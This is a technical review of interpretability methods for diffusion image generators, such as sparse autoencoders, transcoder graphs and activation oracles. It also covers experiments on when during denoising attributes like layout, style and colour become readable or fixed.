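Huang and colleagues tested TIDE on PixArt, a transformer with 28 blocks, using 80,000 captioned images for training and 500 for validation. Compared with an ordinary SAE, TIDE reduced the squared error on the validation images by about a fifth, from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but raised the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations only from 0.962 to 0.964. A much simpler change, training the ordinary SAE on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image, had already raised the similarity from 0.935 to 0.962.

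Some of TIDE's units respond to shadows, some to near or far parts of a scene, and some to an eagle's beak. Huang and colleagues found them by collecting 1,000 images with a chosen feature and looking for units that responded. This confirms that such units exist but gives little evidence about how many of the other units respond to something people could name.

Knowing the step may not be enough to follow a concept through the whole generation. *TA-SAE* (2026) argues that SAEs need a built-in preference for features that develop along the generation's path, and that the usual checks miss failures caused by its absence. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give each unit such a path. They take the activations $a_0,\dots,a_5$ at one position from six of the 50 steps and train a single SAE on all six together.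 Most of what is in one activation was already in the previous one, so they first subtract the part that a linear model can predict:

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

The SAE receives $a_0$ and the five residuals $r_1,\dots,r_5$. Suppose one number in the activation is 0, 0, 2, 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46 at the six saved steps, and the linear model multiplies it by 0.9 at each step. The residuals are then 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, because something new entered at the third step and then faded as the linear model predicted. An SAE trained on the raw activations has to reconstruct four large numbers, while one trained on $a_0$ and the residuals has to reconstruct only the 2.

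On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the residualized SAE explained 31% of the variance in the residuals, compared with 18% for the same kind of SAE trained on raw activations. It was worse at reconstructing the raw activations (47% against 58%), as one would expect given their training targets.

Yeung and colleagues then changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They used a linear classifier to identify the step from the difference between the changed run and the original, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

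| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residualized SAE | 0.45 |
| Same SAE on raw activations | 0.31 |
| One ordinary dictionary applied at every step | 0.35 |
| Separate SAE for each step, on residuals | 0.63 |
| Raw activations, no SAE | 0.51 |

The residualized SAE does better than the other dictionaries whose units span all the steps, but worse than the activations it was trained to explain. Separate SAEs do best because each unit belongs to one step, so the changed units identify the step. The residualized SAE has the advantage that one can identify the step without training a classifier. Each unit's direction shows at which step it mainly acts, and combining this information for the five units that changed most gave the right step in 60% of cases. The figure for the SAE on raw activations was 25%, no better than guessing.

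Those five units are much less useful for identifying the type of edit. A classifier that used them for this scored an AUC of 0.513, barely above chance.

Yeung and colleagues also compared their residualized SAE with a TIDE-like dictionary on DiT. They switched the requested class at one of three steps, then tried to identify that step from five units of each dictionary. They succeeded in 62% of cases with the residualized SAE and 54% with the TIDE-like dictionary.

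### Attributes a model rarely draws

An audit of a generator usually starts from a list of attributes, such as gender or age. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, instead use an SAE to look for attributes that a model can draw but seldom does. They generate many pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and train a Matryoshka SAE on the denoiser's activations. They keep only its coarsest units and give each one the score

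$$s=d\,(1-\nu)$$

Here ν is the share of pictures that activate the unit. The distance d compares the average CLIP embedding of those pictures, weighted by activation, with the average for all the pictures. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1. A unit with d = 0.8 scores 0.76 if ν is 0.05 but only 0.08 if ν is 0.9. The score includes the distance because many rarely active units are noise. For SDXL's pictures of doctors, the highest-scoring units included ones for female doctors, doctors in a framed portrait, and a medical chart in the background.

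GPT-5.2 named the units, and two other models checked every picture for the named attributes. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of various professions, the attributes appeared 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for attributes found by OpenBias. OpenBias was bound to have the higher figure, because it looks for attributes that a model draws too often. The measure also rewards mistakes, since an attribute that GPT-5.2 named in error, and that appeared in no pictures, would look extremely rare. In a study with 25 people, participants on average saw each attribute in 0.7 of 10 pictures of chief executives and 2.6 of 10 pictures of sheriffs, so at least some of the attributes do appear.

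RAIGen works less well on FLUX.1 Schnell, where more of the high-scoring units had no clear meaning. To make rare attributes more common, Sreelatha and colleagues had a language model add the names of those attributes to the prompt. For professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, this brought the deviation from an even distribution down from 0.50 to 0.22. The change came through the text encoder, so it doesn't test whether the units themselves can produce the attributes.

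### Does a unit that fires on an attribute also produce it?

To test whether a unit can produce the attribute it responds to, one can add its direction to the activations during generation. Shabalin and colleagues did this in FLUX and found that the effect often matched the pictures that activated the unit, but only if the prompt was already related to them. For example, a unit for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

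In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from the attribute and look for units that help to produce it. They train an SAE with 65,536 units on the bottleneck of a generator of faces. For each attribute, such as smiling, they then train a linear map that turns the unit activations z into an edit of the layer's activations:

$$\Delta h=Wz+b$$

Training adjusts W and b to increase the edited face's CLIP similarity to "smiling", and penalizes large changes to the picture. The units with the largest weights in W are treated as the ones associated with smiling.

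Each edit's score is the change in a classifier's score for the chosen attribute, divided by the average change for other attributes. Using a single unit, CASL scored 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for SwiftEdit, an image editor, and 3.20 for Asyrp, which learns an edit to the same layer without an SAE. For "big nose", CASL scored 1.06 and the best competitor scored 1.04. Each score comes from 32 portraits that varied widely, so the smaller differences may well be due to chance.

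The units that worked best for editing were too few for reliable recognition. A classifier recognized smiling with 67% accuracy from the top unit alone, where guessing gives 50%, and needed 16 units to reach 99%, but edits with more units were less precise. The editing test also leaves unclear how much the choice of unit matters. To edit with a unit, CASL adds a column of W, which was trained to make faces smile, rather than the direction the SAE learned. Such a vector might add a smile whichever unit it was attached to. Training W on randomly chosen units would test this.

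D-Scope avoids this problem by adding the SAE's own directions. Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches that activate a unit most, each from a different picture, and average their embeddings from SigLIP 2. A user can then search the units with text. For a red dress, D-Scope subtracts the text embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and picks the unit whose average patch is most similar to the result. During generation, it changes the activation h at every position on the dress to

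$$h'=h+\rho\,R(t)\,u$$

where u is the unit's direction with length 1, R(t) is the typical length of activations at that step, and ρ sets the strength. If R(t) is 200 and ρ is 0.15, the added vector has a length of 30.

The test covered 100 attributes in ten scenes each and used SigLIP 2 to measure how much more similar the edited region became to the query. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also generated a picture from a prompt that asked for the change, and used the full difference between its activations and the original's as the direction. On SANA-Sprint, a single unit achieved 86% of the full difference's gain with the best dictionary and 79% on average. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it achieved 78% and 69%. The full difference therefore edits better, but it requires generating the target picture first.

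Choosing the right unit matters. When the search used "red dress" without subtracting "dress", the average gain on SANA-Sprint fell from 0.031 to 0.022, probably because the search often found units for dresses. The absolute gains are less certain, because Xu and colleagues picked the strength with the highest score in each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the unit and to score the result. Testing a random unit in the same way would show how much gain the procedure produces by itself.

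### Why a white stop sign comes out red

An edit with one unit can fail because other units counteract it. To find those units, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace how units in FLUX.1 Schnell influence one another. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector. This lets them follow a unit's effect through the MLPs of later layers. At the same sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs or slightly better. As in TIDE, the transcoders also receive the denoising step as input. Without it, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active units.

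For one picture and one step, Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed. The input to any chosen unit then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier units, plus error terms and a constant. Each earlier unit contributes

$$A=z\,\bigl((g\odot m)\cdot d\bigr)$$

where z is its activation and d its direction. The vector m is a fixed scaling that the denoiser applies to the MLP's output, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and g measures how strongly the chosen unit responds to changes at that point. For the prompt "a white stop sign", suppose a unit that fires on "stop sign" has an activation of 2 and the bracket is 0.4. It adds 0.8 to the input of the unit for red. If a unit for "white" has an activation of 1 and a bracket of −0.5, it subtracts 0.5. The balance is still positive, so the sign turns red.

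These graphs are incomplete. In the simplified graphs, earlier units supplied 46% of the input to units in the image part of the model, and error terms supplied 30%. Mazur and colleagues also chose their examples after looking through about 2,000 units, so their interventions are better evidence than the graphs alone.

They first compared the four denoising steps for 20 image units. The share of influence that came from text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Likewise, suppressing the text units for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, but from none when done during the last two.

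One unit that activates on the word "dog" inhibits cats. Reversing it alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog units alone did so only once. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even though the dog units were suppressed less strongly. Labeling the first unit "dog" because that word activates it would miss its effect on cats.

For colours, Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which units to suppress. They used eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, with 30 noise seeds each. Every intervention suppressed the unit for red, and most also suppressed three text units. One person judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each.

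| Units suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red unit only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red unit and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red unit and the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red unit and the three that most often fire with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
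| Red unit and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The red unit helps to produce red. Also suppressing the units that fire most strongly on the prompt adds little to the effect of suppressing the red unit alone. Suppressing units that fire together with the red unit helps much more, and an ordinary SAE could find those too. Using the graph scores 5.4 points higher still, but that difference isn't statistically significant. The graph's clearer benefit is that fewer objects are destroyed, although the blue strawberry was still destroyed in all 30 pictures, perhaps because a strawberry is hard to recognize without its red.

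The graph had a larger lead in two other generators, where a vision-language model judged the pictures. When the unedited model drew the usual colour, edits based on the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases for FLUX.1 Dev and 65.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Edits based on units that fire together did so in 62.7% and 41.4% of cases, respectively.

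## Can a language model answer questions about a half-finished image from the denoiser's activations?

Someone still has to name the units of a sparse autoencoder, and a probe predicts only the attribute its makers chose. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question in ordinary English and generates an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on the activations of other language models. In one test, a model hinted at a secret word but never stated it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

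Yamamoto and colleagues applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) reads the denoiser's activations partway through generation and answers questions about the finished image. At step 6 of 28, when the preview may show only a smudge where a sofa will be, a user can already ask what the sofa will be made of.

### From 1,024 positions to 64 vectors

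The oracle consists of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a small network that converts the activations into inputs for Llama.

1. Save the activations from one block of the denoiser at the chosen step. For a picture 512 pixels wide, they form a 32-by-32 grid of vectors with 1,536 numbers each.
2. Pass the grid through the small network, which merges neighbouring positions until an 8-by-8 grid is left. Each of the 64 remaining vectors covers roughly 64 by 64 pixels.
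3. Stretch each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length of Llama's own token vectors.
4. Give Llama a text that states the block and the noise level, followed by 64 question marks and the actual question. Replace the vectors of the question marks with the 64 new ones, and let Llama answer.

Before the replacement, the program rescales each new vector $g_i$ to the length of the question mark's vector p:

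$$\tilde g_i=\|p\|\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

If p has length 2 and $g_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, Llama receives (1.2, 1.6). All 64 vectors end up the same length, so only their directions carry information.

For training, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, write about five question-answer pairs per picture, or 2.5 million in all. Two of the five concern what the prompt specifies, such as what a person is repairing, and the other three concern details the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, one question asks for the letter's colour, which was dark green in that picture. The first 1,000 training updates adjust only the small network, because Llama might otherwise learn to ignore vectors that don't yet mean anything. Later updates also adjust a set of add-on weights in Llama.

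Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21, each on activations from blocks 8, 14 and 20 of the denoiser's 24 blocks. Training one oracle took about nine days on a single GPU. They trained each oracle only once and for only one generator, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs or whether they hold for FLUX. An oracle also becomes less accurate the further a step is from the one it was trained on, so following a generation closely would require many oracles.

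### Accuracy at steps 6, 13 and 21

The reading test used 1,000 new prompts and 3,000 questions of each kind. As baselines, the oracle also answered without activations and with activations from the wrong pictures. For a third baseline, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that accepts images, answered from the predicted clean image at the same step. These are the percentages of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

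| What answers the question | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.20% | 35.87% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.20% | 37.53% |
| Vision model with the preview | 23.97% | 43.50% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.30% | 66.60% |

The oracle also beat all three baselines at steps 13 and 21. Across the steps, its accuracy stayed about the same on details in the prompt but tended to rise on open details.

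The activations add 31 points for open details and 43 points for the prompt, so the last row does not show that the oracle reads open details better than the prompt. Many open details are easy to guess, as the first row shows, partly because of how the questions were filtered. Yamamoto and colleagues dropped a question about the prompt if GPT-5.6 Luna could guess the answer with medium confidence, but dropped a question about an open detail only if the model could guess it with high confidence.

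The vision model is also at a disadvantage because it is an off-the-shelf model given blurred previews, while the oracle was trained on millions of questions in the same style as the test questions. Training the vision model on previews with the same training questions would show how much of the oracle's lead comes from the activations.

### Reading the picture or recovering the prompt?

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle for language models can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text. Similarly, an oracle for the denoiser could recover the prompt and guess the rest. To check for this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt alone to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, and the prompt plus the preview to the vision model. As expected, both answered about 80 to 90% of the questions about the prompt correctly, but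 the oracle did better than either on open details at every step.

 

However, the oracle, unlike an ordinary Llama, was trained on 500,000 of Stable Diffusion's own pictures, so it may have learned what Stable Diffusion tends to draw. If Stable Diffusion usually puts a bear in a forest, an oracle that recovers the word "bear" can answer "forest" without reading anything about the background. These tendencies can't explain everything, since accuracy on open details rises from step 6 to step 21 while the prompt stays the same. A direct test would be to generate several pictures from one prompt with different noise and check whether the answers change with the picture.

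The scores also depend on language models at every stage. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and reference answers, and it judged the oracle's answers in the main experiment. Gemini agreed with Luna's verdicts on more than 90% of the oracle's answers at step 6, so a bias toward Luna's own wording can't account for the result. But both judges compared the oracle's answers with the reference answers, not the picture, so a wrong reference would affect both judges' verdicts, and no person checked a sample.

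### Which attributes become readable first

GPT-5.6 Luna sorted the questions about open details into 12 categories. Between steps 6 and 21, the oracle improved relatively little on the placement and presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint. It improved much more on textures, clothing and hair, colours, and exact identities such as an animal's species. Most of the improvement on colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, while most of the improvement on the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

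Yamamoto and colleagues take the small improvements as a sign that the model establishes layout and lighting early. Guessing could also explain the small improvements in some categories. Questions about presence, such as whether a person wears glasses, mostly have yes-or-no answers, so guessing alone gives a high score at step 6 and leaves less room to improve. Measuring each category's accuracy without activations would distinguish between these explanations.

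A wrong answer doesn't show that the information is absent. The activations may hold it in a form that the oracle never learned to read, or the compression to 64 vectors may have removed it. For example, the denoiser receives the whole prompt at every step, yet the oracle gets 45% of the questions about the prompt wrong at step 6. Some of the missing information may be at the text positions, which the oracle doesn't read. Yamamoto and colleagues describe an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues that trained a reader on those positions alone and found that, even in early steps, they held a good deal of information about the finished picture.

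The oracle also does not indicate when it is guessing. Its makers removed answers such as "unknown" from the training data. Karvonen and colleagues report that their own oracles, which were also not trained to express uncertainty, often guess wrong.

### Steering a picture through the oracle's answers

Like a probe, the oracle might recognize pencil sketches by an accidental pattern that has no effect on the drawing. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues trained the denoiser until the oracle's answer changed, then looked at the finished pictures. If the oracle relied on such a pattern, the training would produce more of it without turning the pictures into sketches.

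For each attribute they wrote three questions, each with a desired and an undesired answer, such as "Pencil" and "Photography" for the medium. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac13\sum_{n=1}^{3}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(\ell_n^+-\ell_n^-)}\right)$$

where $\ell_n^+$ and $\ell_n^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the oracle gives to the two answers. If they are −2 and −1, the question contributes 1.31 to the sum, and if they are −1 and −2, it contributes 0.31. An extra term keeps the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were. Training adjusts a small set of add-on weights in the denoiser, using 50 prompts.

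Yamamoto and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. The first was the same procedure, but with the vision model reading the preview in place of the oracle. The second was Concept Sliders, which trains similar add-on weights from a pair of phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". Because a method could produce the attribute by replacing the whole scene, they compared all three at equal limits on the average change to the picture, measured with a similarity score called DreamSim. The table gives the share of pictures in which GPT-5.6 Luna detected the attribute, averaged over eight attributes with 32 new prompts each.

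| Limit on change | Vision model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The comparison with the vision model is more informative because the two procedures differ mainly in what reads the unfinished image. The vision model almost never produced an ink drawing, an anime picture or a pencil sketch at any limit. For a minimal composition, it scored higher than the oracle at the tightest limit (0.41 against 0.31), but in the example shown, it replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display.

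The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders at the tightest limit may be partly due to the settings. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for the oracle and only four for the sliders, each double the one before. When no strength improved the result within the limit, they counted the unedited picture instead, as happened with the sliders for pencil sketches. With more closely spaced strengths, a slider might well have improved the result within the limit. At the loosest limit the lead is only about five points, and they used the same prompts to choose the strengths and to measure success.

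All eight attributes, which also include watercolour, sepia, golden-hour light and rain, affect most or all of the picture. The steering results are so far good evidence that the oracle reads style and atmosphere, but weaker evidence that it reads local details such as the colour of a door.

### Swapping 4 of 1,375 components

In the component experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They estimated how much each component of the denoiser contributed to the difference in the oracle's answers. The components are the MLPs, the attention biases and the attention heads, though the researchers often counted a head's contributions through text and through image positions separately. The blocks studied contain 1,375 components.

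A component's score is

$$s_c=(w_c^{a}-w_c^{b})\cdot\bar g_c$$

where $w_c^a$ and $w_c^b$ are its outputs in the two generations at step 6. The vector $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient, which estimates how strongly the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue" responds to each entry of that output. If the outputs differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), the component scores 0.8.

The scores are only predictions about the oracle's answers. To test them on pictures, Yamamoto and colleagues reran the first generation but replaced the top components' outputs with their outputs from the second, then had GPT-5.6 Luna judge which door colour the resulting picture showed. Broken pictures counted as failures. The success rates below cover five attributes with 16 pairs each.

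| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision model with the preview | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

With four components, the oracle's choice succeeded for 45 of the 80 pairs and the vision model's for 26. Two attributes, the rendering style and whether the subject is wet, account for 15 of the 19 pairs separating them. The oracle and the vision model tied on the main subject, and the oracle led by one pair on the door. The preview at step 6 evidently contains enough to trace a door's colour, but little that helps with style or wetness.

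Like steering, the swap has to change the finished picture to succeed, so the oracle's answers alone can't explain the result. Because the swap applies to all 28 steps, it doesn't show that step 6 determines the attribute. Changing the prompt partway through is a better test of timing.

These components may not be specific to one attribute. MLPs in the early blocks, above all the one in block 0, scored highly for every attribute, so swapping them may carry over much of the second picture at once. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore trained steering weights on only eight components at a time. Steering succeeded in 34.4% of pictures on average with the top eight components for the attribute in question, compared with 16.9% with the top eight for the main subject and 8.1% with eight random ones. The attribute's own components did clearly better than the main subject's at turning vivid pictures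 grey (33.0% against 9.0%) and photographs into oil paintings (59.5% against 27.5%), but the gap was much smaller for turning a red door blue (33.0% against 24.5%).

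## When during denoising is each attribute settled?

The oracle can often identify a sofa's material at step 6 of 28, but this doesn't show that the material is settled by then. An attribute passes three points during generation, which may occur at different steps.

- It is readable once a probe, an SAE or an oracle can predict it from the denoiser's activations.
- It is visible once a person or an image encoder can find it in the predicted clean image.
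- It is fixed once a given intervention can no longer change it.

The denoiser receives the prompt at every step, so if the prompt asks for a red sofa, "red" may be readable from the first step, even though a user could still turn the sofa blue by editing the prompt later. But the sofa's position may already be fixed when the preview shows only a blur.

Whether an attribute is settled also depends on the intervention. Many samplers add no new noise during denoising, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished picture before the first step. With these samplers, an attribute is still open only if some intervention would change it. Interventions that researchers have tried include changing the activations, switching the prompt partway through, and restarting generation from partly denoised pictures.

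### Layout during the first pass

Tinaz and colleagues trained their step-specific SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They recorded what three cross-attention blocks add to the activations: the one in the bottleneck and the nearest one on either side of it. They trained two SAEs for each combination of block and step, one for the pass with the prompt and one for the pass without it. The training data came from 200,000 prompts, and each SAE has 5,120 units.

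To name the units, they generated pictures from 40,000 other prompts and used three vision models to list, locate and outline the objects in them. They named a unit after an object if the area where the unit fired and the area inside the object's outline overlapped by more than 0.5 (shared area divided by combined area). This method is practical to run on many pictures, but it can only name units after objects.

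The program then predicts the layout from the units' names. At each position, it takes the most active units and turns their names into a word vector with Word2Vec, which gives related words similar vectors. It compares this vector with each noun in the prompt, and the positions that match "church" well enough form the church's predicted outline.

Part of a picture's layout can be predicted from the bottleneck at the first denoising step, before the sampler has removed any noise and while the predicted clean image still gives no visual clue to the scene. For 5,000 new prompts, outlines predicted this way had an average overlap score of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. If the predicted and real areas are equally large, that means they share about 41% of their area.

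The overlap rose by the middle step and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues found that the vision models' outlines were often less accurate than the SAE's at the last step, which may explain some of the levelling off. Predictions also became more specific. At the last step, the outline of a church left out its doors and windows, probably because other units covered those areas by then.

Part of the 0.26 score may reflect where objects usually appear, since the main subject of a picture tends to be near the middle. Comparing each predicted outline with a picture made from the same prompt but different noise would show how much of the score is specific to one generation. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting that some activations show a coarse layout about 20% of the way through denoising, while the latent is still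 noisy.

### Moving objects and changing styles

A readable layout could still be open to change, so Tinaz and colleagues tried to move objects. To confine a dog to one quadrant, they changed what the bottleneck block adds at each position, $\Delta_{ij}$, to

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the quadrant}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

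where the $f_c$ are the directions of all units named "dog" and β is the strength, which they scale to the size of the activations at each position. To change the style, they added one unit's direction at every position. Each edit acted during only one stage of generation: the first 40% of the process, the next 40% or the last 20%.

| Stage edited | Object in the chosen quadrant | Similarity to the style rose | Average rise | Change to the picture |
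|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The quadrant test covered ten kinds of object, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The style columns use CLIP similarity between the picture and the words attached to the unit, over 1,000 prompts. The last column is LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look.

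The layout was thus readable at the first step and could still be changed through much of the early stage, but by the middle stage it was hard to change. When Tinaz and colleagues pushed "book" into the top left of one picture at that stage, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left became a book. At least one object's identity could therefore still change after the objects' positions were fixed.

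The early and middle edits are harder to compare because their strengths differed, with a β of 4,000 for the early edits and only 400 for the middle ones. A stronger middle edit might have moved more objects, though the edits were already distorting the pictures at 400.

For style, the size of the rise in similarity is more informative than the success rate, because even a meaningless edit would raise the similarity about half the time. Edits in the middle stage produced a rise about three times as large as edits in the other stages. Early edits changed the picture drastically without giving it the style, and final edits changed only fine texture.

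However, the choice of units favours the middle stage. At the middle step, Tinaz and colleagues picked units for a cartoon look, for paintings and for sea and sand, then used the units with the most similar names at the other two steps. Because the names are of objects, the closest match at the first step may have little to do with cartoons. Names attached to the same unit were also less alike at the first step than at the last (0.588 against 0.664 on a cosine-based score). The attempt to set a style early may therefore have failed partly because it didn't use the right unit.

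### Switching from "a person" to "an old person"

Prompt switching requires no dictionary. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and, at a chosen step, replaces it with "a realistic photo of an old person" for the remaining steps. A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished picture is old.

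They repeat this with 100 noise seeds for each switching point. Before doing so, they discard seeds that produce an old person even without the switch, and if too few seeds remain, they also steer the first part of the generation away from the attribute. The share of successful pictures is the insertion-success curve:

$$C(\tau)=\frac{\text{pictures that show the attribute after a switch at }\tau}{\text{all pictures}},\qquad \tau_q=\min\{\tau:\,C(\tau)\ge q\}$$

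Denoising time τ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. The crossing point $\tau_{50}$ is the latest moment at which a switch still works in half of the pictures, and $\tau_{70}$ is the same for 70%. For example, if a switch succeeds in 90% of pictures at τ = 0.8, 70% at 0.6, 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.3, then $\tau_{70}$ is 0.6 and $\tau_{50}$ is 0.5. A larger crossing point means the switch has to come sooner, so the attribute settles earlier.

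Sammani and colleagues tested about 800 pairings of a scene with an attribute or object on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour settled early. Age and gender settled around the middle, and accessories such as glasses usually settled last among the attributes of people. In SDXL, accessories had an average $\tau_{70}$ of 0.53 and $\tau_{50}$ of 0.41, which means that with 40 steps, a switch after step 19 works about 70% of the time and a switch after step 24 works half of the time.

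When an attribute settles can differ greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. A baby could be added later in denoising when the scene was a playground than when it was a bus stop, while a teenager could be added later at the bus stop. Medical scrubs settled earlier on a street than in a hospital, and a suit settled earlier in a hospital than on a street. Sammani and colleagues conclude that unusual combinations have to be added earlier in denoising.

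Another explanation is that unusual combinations are harder to draw or recognize. Suppose a switch at τ = 0.6 keeps three quarters of the full prompt's success rate. C(0.6) is then 0.75 if the full prompt always works, which is above the 70% line, but only 0.60 if it works 80% of the time, which is below the line. The attribute in the second case appears to settle earlier, although the prompt loses its influence at the same rate in both. Dividing each curve by its value at τ = 1 would remove this effect.

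Combining two attributes usually made little difference to when each could enter. A coat and snowy weather each had nearly the same curve together as alone. But when "female" and "sketch" entered together, both could enter later than either could alone.

Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse, switching from "an old person" back to "a person". Removing an attribute tended to stop working considerably earlier in denoising than inserting one. They suggest that starting with the attribute primes the model towards it. The new prompt is also a weak instruction, because a picture of an old person still matches "a person". Switching to "a young person" would push the denoiser to remove the wrinkles.

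### Rectified-flow models and noise schedules

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, which predict a velocity along a nearly straight path from noise to picture. Sammani and colleagues found that attributes generally settled earlier and over a narrower range of steps in these two models than in the other three. For accessories, $\tau_{50}$ was 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.41 in SDXL.

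As with Prasad and colleagues' maps, part of the difference may come from the schedulers. Each model in the comparison kept its own scheduler and guidance setting, and two samplers at the same τ can have different amounts of noise left. Suppose two models both settle the weather when noise and picture are equally strong. If one sampler reaches that level after 15 of 50 steps and the other after 25, the crossing points are 0.7 and 0.5, and the first model appears to settle the weather earlier. Plotting the curves against noise level would show how much of the difference comes from the denoisers.

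### How hard one pushes

Results on layout depend heavily on the strength of the intervention. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Is Not Layout* that image generators usually put the first object named in the prompt on the left. In 500 FLUX-dev cases where this had happened, they swapped the order of the two names during denoising. The finished picture followed the new order in 23 to 25% of cases when they made the swap at step 1, but in only 1 to 2% when they made it at step 5.

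This seems much earlier than in Tinaz and colleagues' experiment, where edits during the first 20 of 50 steps put 80% of objects in the chosen quadrant. The order of two names only hints at position, so even a slight tendency toward one layout in the unfinished picture may override it. Tinaz and colleagues instead changed the activations directly and strongly at every position. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap comes from the type of intervention or the model.

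Restarting generation partway through requires no push. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) used a small NVIDIA model that generates pictures from ten classes without a prompt. Khilar paused 320 generations at 12 noise levels each, restarted every paused picture 12 times with different random noise, and counted the resulting classes. Khilar considered an outcome settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the original picture, at that noise level and at all lower ones.

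The model settled the choice between vehicle and animal first, once the noise fell below a median level of 2.4, and the exact class once it fell below 1.1, about half that level. These levels are standard deviations on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, so the numbers are weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, but the method defines "settled" clearly without relying on a prompt or a dictionary.

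Khilar also tried a method that needs less compute, which finds the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two groups. It ranked the pairs of classes in nearly the same order (correlation 0.73 to 0.88), but rescaling the scores alone changed the noise level of the split by a median factor of 4.5. The time at which an attribute first becomes readable has the same weakness, since it depends on what is used to read the attribute and on the accuracy required.

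### Why the studies disagree about style

Style is among the first attributes to settle in Sammani and colleagues' results, but Tinaz and colleagues could set it best in the middle stage. The results probably differ mostly because the interventions last for different lengths of time. Sammani and colleagues keep the new prompt until the end of denoising, so their curve shows how late it can be introduced and still work. Tinaz and colleagues confine each edit to one stage, which tests whether that stage is enough by itself.

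Suppose a picture becomes a cartoon only if the model is guided toward a cartoon throughout steps 21 to 40 of 50. Switching to a cartoon prompt then works only if the switch happens by step 20 (τ = 0.6), which suggests that style settles fairly early. An edit applied only during steps 21 to 40 also works, but one applied only during steps 1 to 20 has no effect because the original prompt then finishes the picture as a photograph. The edits therefore suggest that style forms in the middle.

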